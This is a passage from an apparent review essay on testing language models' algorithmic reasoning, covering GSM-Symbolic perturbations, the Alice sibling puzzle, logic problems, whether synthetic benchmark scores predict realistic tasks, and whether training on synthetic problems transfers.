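Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a larger change. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The versions require the same steps but have different answers, so they aren't matched pairs unless only the names change. In a separate test, the researchers added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the accuracies they reported, in per cent:

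| | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. But the strongest models lost little or nothing when only names and numbers changed, so for them the evidence of imitation comes mostly from the problems with irrelevant clauses added.

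*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) criticizes the significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues) for treating accuracy on the original questions as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. A score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 82% to 94%, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall to 82.1% could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions because the new versions come from the same 100 questions and an ideal reasoner would score the same on every version.

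Each original question has 50 related versions, so a better analysis compares results within each question. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did this in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* for 20 of the original 25 models, all with under 30 billion parameters. They found a significant change in only eight, including Phi-3.5-mini. With 100 original questions, the test could have missed small losses in the other twelve.

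Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. When they adjusted for this, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Harder arithmetic therefore caused part of the apparent failure of reasoning.

They then changed the prompt format to look for causes, and the likely causes differed between models. Phi-2's loss of accuracy disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests errors in carrying out the calculations. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the prompt's worked examples listed the given quantities before solving, which is consistent with errors in tracking what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, the researchers found no explanation except learned patterns. These diagnoses are tentative because a loss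 can stop being statistically significant without becoming much smaller, and a new format changes several things at once.

### Were the irrelevant clauses really irrelevant?

In one *GSM-Symbolic* question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

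In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of which were usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 clauses it judged truly irrelevant. One excluded clause mentions last month's sale price, which a reader might take as the price to use. On the questions with the remaining clauses, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

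GPT-4o was the same version as in 2024, so the choice of clauses must explain its recovery, not better training. However, a model chose which clauses to keep, and those it classified as clearly irrelevant may also be the ones models most easily ignore. Opus 4.6 also classified the clauses, and the two models often disagreed (one kept 12% and the other 36%), but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

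Some answers are still wrong even when the wording is ambiguous. A reader might wonder why the question mentions the five small kiwis, but Oliver still has them, so 185 is wrong. The retest shows that a large part of the original drop probably came from a fault in the test, and that two of Anthropic's recent models handle clearly irrelevant clauses well, though it doesn't show that they ignore every misleading detail.

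### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler problem, which they call "Alice in Wonderland". If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions that differ only in the numbers, none greater than seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt type.

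Most models from 2024 and earlier were right less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, and with 60 runs of each, chance can't explain that difference.

To find the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The models did well on all three questions. The last has the same answer as the original question, so the models could evidently read the sentence and do the addition.

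The remaining step, seeing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, is part of recovery. But a model that always missed this step would fail whatever the numbers were. Accuracy depended strongly on the numbers, which suggests that something else was also involved, such as associations with similar puzzles in the training data.

The researchers also found signs of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after they published the problem. It was nearly always right on the published version but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the published problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but stayed low on the unpublished one. Contamination can therefore produce Claude's pattern of results, though this experiment doesn't show that it did.

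The original puzzle is ambiguous because Alice might have half-siblings. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore wrote a version about friends, with an extra sentence to remove the ambiguity, and accuracy still varied strongly. A more serious problem is that all this evidence comes from a handful of related puzzles, and the researchers call this lack of variety a key limitation.

Reasoning models did better, but unevenly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% on the friends problem, but 79.8% on the much harder 2024 AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning, scored 72.6% on the AIME and 0.3% on the friends problem. o1-preview and o3-mini each averaged above 70% across three problems from this family, and their scores varied only weakly between versions of each problem. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that contamination may have helped these two models. That caution is reasonable,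 but it makes the test hard to pass, because even a high score may be attributed to contamination.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether 2026 models still have this weakness. Other evidence suggests that some sensitivity to surface features remains, at least when models answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed this sensitivity on altered riddles when they answered that way.

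### Varying structure and wording separately

In the studies of Alice and GSM8K, it is hard to tell how much changing the numbers affects difficulty. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) had more control over difficulty in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Their problems are lists of statements of the form "Ann comes to the party or Ben stays away (or both)". The model has to decide whether all the statements can be true together and, if they can, give a guest list that satisfies them. A simple procedure solves these problems quickly, however long the list is.

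This list of statements has no solution: Ann comes or Ben comes; Ann comes or Ben stays away; Ann stays away or Cai comes; Ann stays away or Cai stays away. The first two statements mean that Ann must come whatever Ben does, and the last two mean that she must stay away whatever Cai does. Es-sebbani and colleagues hide such contradictions in long chains that the model has to follow statement by statement.

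The experiment used problems with several kinds of logical structure, each written in six fixed wordings. One wording used the vocabulary of logic, and the others described parties, teams, letters, lit rooms and locked doors. Accuracy was similar in all six, so everyday vocabulary did not particularly hurt these models' accuracy when every statement kept a clear, regular form. If the models had relied on recalling problems in logical vocabulary, they should have done worse on the everyday wordings.

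The structure of the problem mattered far more than its wording. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20B, gave a valid solution to 98.3% of 50-statement problems in which pairs of statements directly fix the values of some variables. With the same number of statements and the same six wordings, it solved 8.3% of problems in which most variables must match, or be the opposite of, one of a few others. A single mistake can spread in these problems. An average over all problems would hide the difference between the two kinds.

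GPT-OSS-120B never ran out of tokens, so a token limit can't explain its failures. The limit matters for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was allowed half as many tokens and reached its limit in 30.5% of its answers. Comparing the two models therefore partly measures how much they write.

Irrelevant statements about other variables lowered accuracy on three of the four main kinds of problem. The order of the statements also affected accuracy, and shuffling them even raised it on the kind with matching variables, perhaps because neighbouring statements had led the models into an early mistake. These results support the explanation that long or noisy text weakens execution, since each statement was as easy to read as before.

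Es-sebbani and colleagues also had a language model turn each statement into a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. With similar numbers of statements, accuracy was about 25 points lower than with the fixed wordings. They attribute this mainly to noise and a less visible structure, and report that models could still recover the statements when asked. Because each statement became two or three sentences, it is hard to tell whether the drop comes from trouble recovering the statements or from the added length. Giving a model both the story and the correct list of statements would help separate the two. If accuracy returned to its earlier level, the likely problem would be recovery, and if it stayed low, the likely problem would be the extra text.

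Some of the 25 points may also come from faulty stories. An automatic check confirmed which two characters a paragraph mentions and what it asserts about each, but not that the paragraph says "at least one of these is true" rather than, say, "both are true". Even if only 1% of the paragraphs were wrong, about 39% of problems with 50 statements would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>), though not every error would change the answer.

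### Does a gap show that a model isn't reasoning?

People reason better about a problem under some descriptions than others. A model's failure on one wording therefore doesn't show that it wasn't reasoning when it solved the same problem in another. Some people conclude that it does, because they think a reasoner works from the problem itself, which hasn't changed. This argument assumes that genuine reasoning works equally well under every description.

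In *The Understanding Process*, the psychologists Herbert Simon and John Hayes (1976) studied how people solve disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move disks between three pegs one at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In one disguise, three monsters pass globes of different sizes to one another. The globes act as disks and the monsters as pegs. In another, each monster keeps its globe but shrinks or grows it, so the monsters act as disks and the globe sizes as pegs. The rules correspond exactly, so every solution to one version translates into a solution to any other.

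*Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985) found that people took 16 times as long, on average, to solve some versions of a problem as others. The description affected how easily they could learn the rules, keep them in mind and plan ahead. It would be odd to conclude from this gap that they couldn't reason, and a gap between descriptions can't by itself prove that a model isn't reasoning either.

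The comparison between people and models has limits. People struggled largely because of limited working memory, finding it hard to plan even two moves ahead while keeping unfamiliar rules in mind. This explanation applies less to a model, which has the whole prompt available at every step and can write notes. Kotovsky and colleagues also measured time, while most studies of models measure accuracy. Taking half an hour to solve a problem is different from quickly giving a wrong answer. Some recent models behave more like the people in these experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reasoned at much greater length about planning problems with meaningless names but lost little accuracy.

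Mirzadeh and colleagues make a narrower argument that avoids some of these difficulties. They say that a true reasoner who solves a school arithmetic question should also solve it when the names are changed. They accept that people make mistakes too, but believe that such mistakes are very rare in simple arithmetic with paper at hand. They provide no measurements of people, though the claim is plausible when only names change. It is less plausible when the new wording is hard to read. For example, altered spelling in linguistics problems lowered people's accuracy about as much as it lowered that of reasoning models.

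We can also reasonably expect more from a tool than from a person. A conventional planning program does equally well in every vocabulary, and nobody would accept a calculator whose accuracy depended on what was being counted. A hospital could reject a model whose accuracy falls by 20 points when a different receptionist writes the notes, even if a tired employee would do no better. That drop is a reason not to rely on the model, but we can't infer from it what the model is doing when it succeeds.

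A model can therefore have a skill without showing it under every description. It has the skill, at least within some range, if it solves new instances under some ordinary description and neither recall nor a shortcut can explain its success. To show the skill under every description, it must also be accurate under the least favourable one. Low accuracy under a single wording rules this out, but doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

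Evidence that a model lacks the skill has to come from tests whose wording makes the problem easy to recover. GPT-OSS-120B's 8.3% accuracy is stronger evidence of this than any result on a story, because the statements were in plain, regular sentences. However, the model solved 83.3% of problems of the same kind with ten statements, which suggests that it has the skill but can't apply it reliably to longer problems.

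The distinction also affects what a user should do. If the queue model fails on the receptionist's notes but succeeds when given a correct list of arrivals and departures, the hospital needs a reliable way to turn the notes into that list. A person could check the list, and an ordinary program could then maintain the queue. Better notes won't help if the model fails even with the correct list.

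## Do scores on synthetic tasks predict scores on realistic ones?

Realistic tests take more work to build than synthetic ones. To test models on a receptionist's notes, somebody has to collect the notes, work out the right answers and check for ambiguity, while a program can write thousands of queue problems in minutes. If scores on the queue problems predicted scores on the notes, a hospital could use the queue problems alone, even if every model did somewhat worse on the notes.

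*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that scores on synthetic tasks can predict scores on realistic ones. The researchers paired five kinds of everyday task with short Python programs that require similar steps, and had models work out what each program does without running it. They concluded that code is often a good stand-in for the everyday task and much easier to produce.

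### Five everyday tasks and their code

Suppose Ann has five apples and Ben has two, and Ann gives Ben three. In code, this is a = 5, b = 2, a = a − 3, b = b + 3. Asking how many apples Ben has is the same as asking for the final value of b, which is 5. The five pairs are:

| Everyday task | Code | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| People exchange goods, and the model works out how many one of them ends up with | A list of instructions that change variables | 10 to 50 exchanges or lines |
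| The same, but only some of the exchanges affect the answer | A program in which only a "critical path" of five instructions matters | 10 to 50 exchanges or lines |
| The same, but the model keeps track of several people's goods | A program with several results | 10 to 50 exchanges or lines |
| A repeated calculation, such as how many apples somebody buys in two months | Loops inside loops | More levels of repetition |
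| Finding, say, the third-heaviest object in a group | Sorting a list of numbers | More objects |

La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which date from 2023 and 2024. The models used chain of thought but no code tools. Each test had 90 programs, in three runs of 30, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about five points. The results can therefore show broad trends but not small gaps.

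On simple exchanges, accuracy on the code and on the stories fell together as the problems got longer. GPT-4 did better on the stories and GPT-4o did better on the code, especially on long problems. When GPT-4o got a story wrong, it had often updated only one side of an exchange, for example by taking apples from Ann without giving them to Ben. In code, each update has its own line, so it is harder to overlook.

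Scores on the synthetic and everyday versions also rose and fell together for all three models when the task was to keep track of several people's goods. The same was true for repeated calculations, but accuracy on the everyday version was lower and more erratic.

The critical-path results were less uniform. GPT-4's scores on the two versions matched closely, and Llama always did better on the code. GPT-4o did well on short programs, but its accuracy fell to zero as they got longer. In its wrong answers, it often stopped partway through, skipped updates or used a variable's old value after the program had set it to zero. If a limit on answer length made it stop, some of these failures are weak evidence about its ability to follow the program.

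The sorting pair is the weakest. Llama's accuracy fell steadily on both versions, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o unexpectedly did better at sorting in code when the problems were harder. The code version requires a whole sorted list and the everyday version only one object, so they aren't a matched pair. Models also don't always follow the given program. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Turbo traced the program on short lists and often made mistakes, but on lists of 40 numbers it wrote much less and gave the sorted list directly, usually correctly.

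### When code measures recall

Another weakness of code as a stand-in is that models have seen famous programs many times. La Malfa and colleagues slightly changed five of these programs. For instance, they turned a program that sorts in ascending order into one that sorts in descending order, and a test of whether n is prime into a test of whether n + 1 is. They also replaced the programs' names with neutral ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the famous versions but much less accurate on the altered ones, though these were about as long and took about as many steps. Telling the models to simulate every instruction helped only a little.

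A score on famous programs would therefore overestimate performance on an everyday task that has no famous solution. The exchange programs largely avoid this problem because their instructions are random.

Contamination can also affect scores on realistic tasks. La Malfa and colleagues wrote code versions of a published set of everyday problems about tracking objects. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did very well on both versions, while Llama did much better on the code. But an older OpenAI model, given the beginnings of some of the published problems, completed them almost word for word, including the answers. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o also memorised the problems, their high scores on the everyday version don't show that skill with code carries over.

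### Correlated across what?

La Malfa and colleagues describe the scores on most of their pairs as correlated, meaning that a given model's accuracy falls on both versions as the problems get longer. Almost any two tasks that get harder with length will show this correlation, even if they require different skills. For example, scores on spelling words backwards and adding up bills would probably correlate in the same way.

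Like a correlation across models, a correlation across lengths doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose a model's accuracy on code is 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 30% at five lengths, and its accuracy on the stories is 20 points lower at each. The correlation is 1.0, but anyone who used the code scores to estimate the story scores would overestimate them by 20 points. They could subtract 20 points, but they would need a realistic test to find the size of the gap, and it might be different for the next model.

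A hospital choosing a model needs to know how code scores and story scores correlate across models. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on code, and 60%, 70% and 80% on stories. The correlation is −1, so a hospital that chose the model with the best code score would get the one that does worst on stories.

Both patterns can occur in the same data. In this invented example, each cell gives accuracy on code and then on stories:

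| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | 100 / 70 | 90 / 80 | 80 / 90 |
| Medium problems | 90 / 60 | 80 / 70 | 70 / 80 |
| Long problems | 80 / 50 | 70 / 60 | 60 / 70 |

The correlation between the two scores is 1 across lengths within each model, −1 across models at each length, and zero across all nine pairs. A claim that two tests are correlated therefore means little unless we know whether the models, the lengths or both varied.

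La Malfa and colleagues tested only three models, too few to establish a correlation across models. The models' ranking might also change with the wording, since GPT-4 did better on the story version of simple exchanges and GPT-4o did better on the code version.

### Puzzles and software tasks

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested several models on both synthetic puzzles and tasks from real software. In the main puzzle, the model has to rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items. For example, two swaps turn 3 1 2 into 1 3 2 and then 1 2 3. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60.

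The realistic tasks come from three existing benchmarks: fixing bugs in software repositories, completing tasks on websites, and writing database queries. Four of the twelve models in the study have results on the puzzles and on all three kinds of task. These are their accuracies, in per cent, without tools:

| | Puzzles deeper than 20 swaps | Software bugs | Website tasks | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
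| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| o3-mini | 42.1 | 36.8 | 33.4 | 43.7 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. In these figures, the correlation across models between puzzle scores and scores on each realistic task is above 0.99. A model's puzzle score is never more than nine points from its score on a realistic task.

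This agreement is weaker evidence for synthetic tests than it looks. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically about 4% of the time. More importantly, the models may differ in general ability, in which case many other tests would put them in the same order.

Guo and colleagues also chose realistic tasks that, like the puzzles, require a model to keep track of changes. They kept only bugs that require tracking at least three variables across at least two files, website tasks with at least five steps, and queries that combine at least three tables. The agreement between synthetic and realistic scores may not extend to bugs that are hard for other reasons, such as a vague user report.

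How close the synthetic and realistic scores are depends on which puzzles we count. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, but its accuracy over all depths works out to about 42%, far above its accuracy on the software bugs. Researchers can adjust the difficulty of a synthetic test until its score matches a realistic one, but only if they already know the realistic score.

Guo and colleagues also compare the tasks by a measure that depends less on the mix of puzzles. They call it the deterministic horizon, and it is the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. They assume that a model makes more errors the further it gets into a problem. For GPT-4o, they estimate the chance of an error at step i as 0.02 + 0.001i. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most about

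exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 35 steps.

The four models' horizons are 22 to 31 swaps on the puzzles and one to five steps shorter on the realistic tasks. If this pattern held for other models, a model's puzzle score would roughly predict the length of the realistic tasks it can handle. But it is unclear how to count the steps of a realistic task. The database queries average 4.2 tables and 7.8 conditions, yet their reported horizons are 21 to 30 steps.

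Even on the puzzles alone, the choice of measure can change how models rank, so anyone using puzzle scores to predict realistic performance has to choose between measures. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps against 22) but lower accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%).

### Do commonsense benchmarks predict practical tasks?

To find out whether agreement between two tests reflects more than general ability, researchers need more models and some unrelated tests for comparison. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) does this for commonsense reasoning, using 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers correlated the models' rankings on four commonsense benchmarks with their rankings on eight tasks that need similar knowledge in a richer context.

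Some correlations were high. WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a task about characters' false beliefs. Benchmark scores also correlated well with TRIP, a task about whether a sequence of everyday actions is physically possible. But several correlations with a task about what speakers imply were negative. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a practical task typically shared about one model, and a model's rank differed by six places on average between the two.

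The researchers then controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, which cover grammar, mathematics and science. They predicted both sets of scores from these factors and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but some may still be real, since 23 models are few for an analysis that has to account for six families as well as size and other scores.

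A second analysis was more favourable. The researchers fitted a prediction rule to five model families and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. With commonsense scores included, the rule explained 48% of the variation in accuracy on the false-belief task and 45% on TRIP. Without them, it explained 4% on TRIP and did worse on the false-belief task than guessing the average for every model. No version of the rule did better than guessing the average on sarcasm or on a test of interpreting what speakers feel.

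Some of the weak correlations may be due to small tests. One task has 31 questions and another has 60, so chance has a large effect on the scores. This lowers the correlation between two tests even when they measure the same skill. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning the share of the variation in each test's scores that isn't due to chance. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a true correlation of 1 would be measured as about 0.67, on average. Any comparison between a large synthetic test and a few dozen hand-written problems will have the same difficulty.

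The study also tested improved versions of the benchmarks, including WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande's sentences. WinoWhat's correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35, against 0.88 for WinoGrande, and none of the other improved versions was clearly a better predictor than its original. Rewriting a benchmark can therefore change which models do well without making it a better predictor, and the same could happen when researchers rewrite formal prompts as stories.

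These results provide little direct evidence about algorithmic reasoning. Only TRIP requires anything close to carrying out a procedure, because the model has to track how objects change. The models also didn't write out any reasoning. They were scored on which of the given answers they assigned the highest probability, and none of them is a recent reasoning model. The method still applies to tests of algorithmic reasoning. To be convincing, a high correlation between a queue probe and a realistic task should hold up in a comparison with unrelated tests, and it should help predict the scores of models from a new family.

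### Separating a skill from general ability

Psychologists use latent factor models to separate general ability from particular skills. A latent factor is an ability that nobody can observe directly but that affects scores on several tests. The basic model is

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one language model's scores on p tests, and f is the list of its levels on k abilities, where k is smaller than p. L is a p-by-k table whose entries, called loadings, give how strongly each test depends on each ability. The list e contains the part of each score that is specific to that test, including luck and the effects of the test's format.

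Suppose three tests, on queues, stacks and European capitals, draw on two abilities, following procedures and knowing facts. We measure abilities and scores in standard deviations from the average. The loadings on procedures and facts are 0.8 and 0.2 for queues, 0.7 and 0.3 for stacks, and 0.1 and 0.9 for capitals. Apart from the errors in e, a model that is one standard deviation above average at procedures and one below at facts should score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on queues, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on stacks and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on capitals.

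In practice, researchers know only the scores, so they use software to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests, and then interpret the factors. If queues and stacks load mainly on one factor and capitals on another, that is evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Some of the tasks are close to algorithmic reasoning, such as keeping track of objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between tasks across models was 0.64. After the thesis removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average was 0.48.

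In a standard factor model of these scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, so what looks like a broad reasoning ability may largely be an effect of size.

The thesis proposes a different model, which lets size influence the abilities directly and stretches the scores so that differences near the top and bottom count for more. Ignoring guessing, a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. In this model, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

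This seems to come from stretching the scores, although the thesis credits it to separating size from ability. An analysis that stretched the scores but left out size found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Whether benchmarks seem to measure one ability or several can therefore depend on the scale researchers use for the scores.

The thesis also tested whether abilities estimated from 18 of the tasks could predict scores on the remaining one. It fitted the prediction to the models in the bottom 80% on that task and tested it on the top 20%. The new method's average squared error was 1.16 on the stretched scale, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on benchmark scores and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the new method and the earlier one wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

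Benchmark scores were therefore much better predictors than model size, but not for every task. One of the largest errors came from using scores on 18 other reasoning tasks to predict scores on "Web of lies". That task is a simple step-by-step procedure in everyday language, in which the model follows a chain of statements about who is telling the truth.

The same method could test the effect of wording more directly. Researchers could give many models formal and realistic versions of tasks for several procedures, such as queues, sorting and shortest paths. If both versions of each procedure's tasks loaded on the same factor, formal scores would be good evidence of the skill. If the realistic versions shared their own factor across procedures, models would seem to differ in a separate ability to identify the underlying problem in a text.

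### When every model passes the synthetic test

A test can't predict differences between models that all get the same score on it. Li, Ren and colleagues found this with long texts in *CoPE* (2026). They trained three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, that differ only in how they represent each token's position. One uses the standard method, one abruptly removes some of the position signals ("hard clipping"), and the third, CoPE, fades those signals out.

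The researchers compared the versions on HELMET, a 2025 benchmark that includes summarising long documents and answering questions about them. They also used synthetic tests, such as finding a fact planted in a long irrelevant text (the "needle in a haystack"). The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Needle test, 64,000 tokens | Summaries, 64,000 tokens | Needle test, 256,000 tokens | Summaries, 256,000 tokens |
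|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.7 | 11.1 | 60.5 | 9.1 |
| Hard clipping | 99.3 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 8.6 |
| CoPE | 99.7 | 30.9 | 78.5 | 32.4 |

At 64,000 tokens, all three versions scored almost perfectly on the needle test, but CoPE's summaries scored nearly three times as high as the standard version's. On another synthetic test, which involves looking up numbers, scores stayed near 35% at almost every length, so the test didn't show that longer texts are harder. Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are poor proxies for real performance on long texts.

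Their figures support a milder conclusion. At 256,000 tokens, the needle test was hard enough to separate the versions, and it ranked them in the same order as the summaries did. Even at 64,000 tokens, a harder needle test with distracting facts ranked them in that order, with scores of 99.7, 96.0 and 89.3, but it gave little idea of how much better CoPE's summaries were.

This comparison covers three versions of one small model, and finding a planted fact involves little procedure, so it is only indirect evidence about algorithmic reasoning. But perfect scores are a problem for any probe. If every candidate gets 100% on queues with ten operations, the hospital can't use the scores to choose between them. Because its test is generated rather than fixed, the hospital can have the generator write longer sequences until the scores spread out.

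### Why a failure can be more informative than a success

A low score on a synthetic test can be better evidence about realistic performance than a high one. Suppose a model solves 30% of formal prompts, and executing the algorithm is no easier in the realistic version. Apart from lucky answers, its realistic accuracy can then be no higher than about 30%, even if it always identifies the formal problem in the description. A model that solves 95% of formal prompts could have a realistic accuracy anywhere from zero to about 95%, depending on how often it identifies the problem correctly.

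The evidence from software and long texts fits this pattern. The four models that did poorly on deep puzzles also did poorly on realistic tasks that require similar tracking, but among models with near-perfect scores on the needle test, some wrote much worse summaries than others.

Failing a synthetic test suggests that a model may fail on realistic tasks but doesn't prove it, because the realistic version can sometimes be easier, as it was for DeepSeek-R1 on EHOP's inverted colouring problems. A model may also fail because the test problems are longer than any it would meet at work, or because it isn't allowed to use tools. The twelve models in Guo and colleagues' study got between 76% and 94% of the deep puzzles right when they had access to a program that solves them, compared with 17% to 42% without it.

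A hospital could therefore use a queue probe to rule out weak models, as long as the generated queues are no longer than its real ones and the models have the same tools they would have in actual use. The hospital would still have to test the remaining models on the receptionist's notes.

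## Does training on synthetic problems improve performance on realistic ones?

If two tasks require the same skill, training that makes a model better at one should also make it better at the other. For instance, practice on generated queue problems should help a model follow a receptionist's notes. Checking whether training on one task improves the other is a stronger test than a correlation across models, because models that score well on both tasks may just be larger or newer. Comparing one model before and after training holds its size and earlier training fixed.

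Even when the tasks share a skill, the realistic gain may be small. Suppose a model recovers the queue from the notes half the time and executes the operations correctly in 60% of those cases, so it solves 30% of the problems written as notes. If training on formal prompts raises execution to 90% and leaves recovery unchanged, accuracy rises by 30 points on the formal prompts but only by 15 on the notes. If execution was already almost perfect, the training can help very little.

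Scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the skill. Training may teach a model to put its answer where the marking program reads it, or to write out more steps, and either habit would raise its scores on many unrelated tests. Template recall can instead produce a large gain on generated problems and none on realistic ones. The best control, which few studies include, is a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training in the same format on problems that don't need the skill.

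### Where transfer stopped in 2024

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to imitate worked solutions to graph problems. Their benchmark, NLGift, has five levels, each further from the training problems than the last:

| What changes between training and test | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | From "node 1 is connected to node 3" to "Alice and Carol are friends" |
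| Numbers | From whole numbers up to 10 to decimals |
| Structure | From graphs with up to 10 nodes to graphs with 11 to 25 |
| Kind of reasoning | From shortest paths to sorting tasks that depend on one another |
| Real-world task | From graph problems to ordering the steps of getting a glass of milk |

A gain on the new problems is easier to interpret next to the gain from training on those problems directly. The researchers therefore calculate the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

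PGR = (accuracy after training on other problems − accuracy before) / (accuracy after training on the same kind of problem − accuracy before).

Before training, Llama 2 solved 1.8% of shortest-path problems about friends. Training on friendship problems raised this to 24.2%, and training on formal lists of links raised it to 12.2%. The PGR is (12.2 − 1.8) / (24.2 − 1.8), or 0.46, so training on the formal lists produced a little under half the gain of training on the friendship problems. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after training on the formal lists than after training on the friendship problems, which gives a PGR above 1.

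Across the first three levels, training on a different version produced a significant gain in 75% of cases, and the PGR reached 0.8 in 35%. Graph size was the biggest obstacle. When the kind of reasoning changed, only eight of 24 cases showed a significant gain, none reached a PGR of 0.8, and performance fell in nine. On the real-world tasks, performance improved significantly in 6% of cases and fell in 69%.

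These are GPT-3.5's scores on the four real-world tasks:

| | StrategyQA | ExplaGraphs | Knowledge Crosswords | Proscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.8 | 84.5 | 56.6 | 54.9 |
| After training on all the graph tasks | 67.8 | 77.4 | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| After training on the real-world task itself | 78.4 | 94.6 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| PGR | 0.22 | −0.70 | −0.23 | −0.20 |

GPT-3.5 could clearly learn these tasks, but not from graph problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorise patterns. But the real-world tasks are a poor test of that conclusion because they require knowledge that isn't in the prompt. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, and Proscript asks for the steps of an everyday activity in order. To order the steps of getting milk, a model has to know that the fridge must be open before the milk comes out. Once it knows which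 steps depend on which, sorting them is easy. A generated sorting problem lists every dependency, so it trains only the sorting, and a model could learn to do that perfectly without improving on Proscript.

That doesn't explain why scores fell. Copying 1,000 solutions in a rigid format may have damaged abilities the model already had.

### Does it help to reward answers instead?

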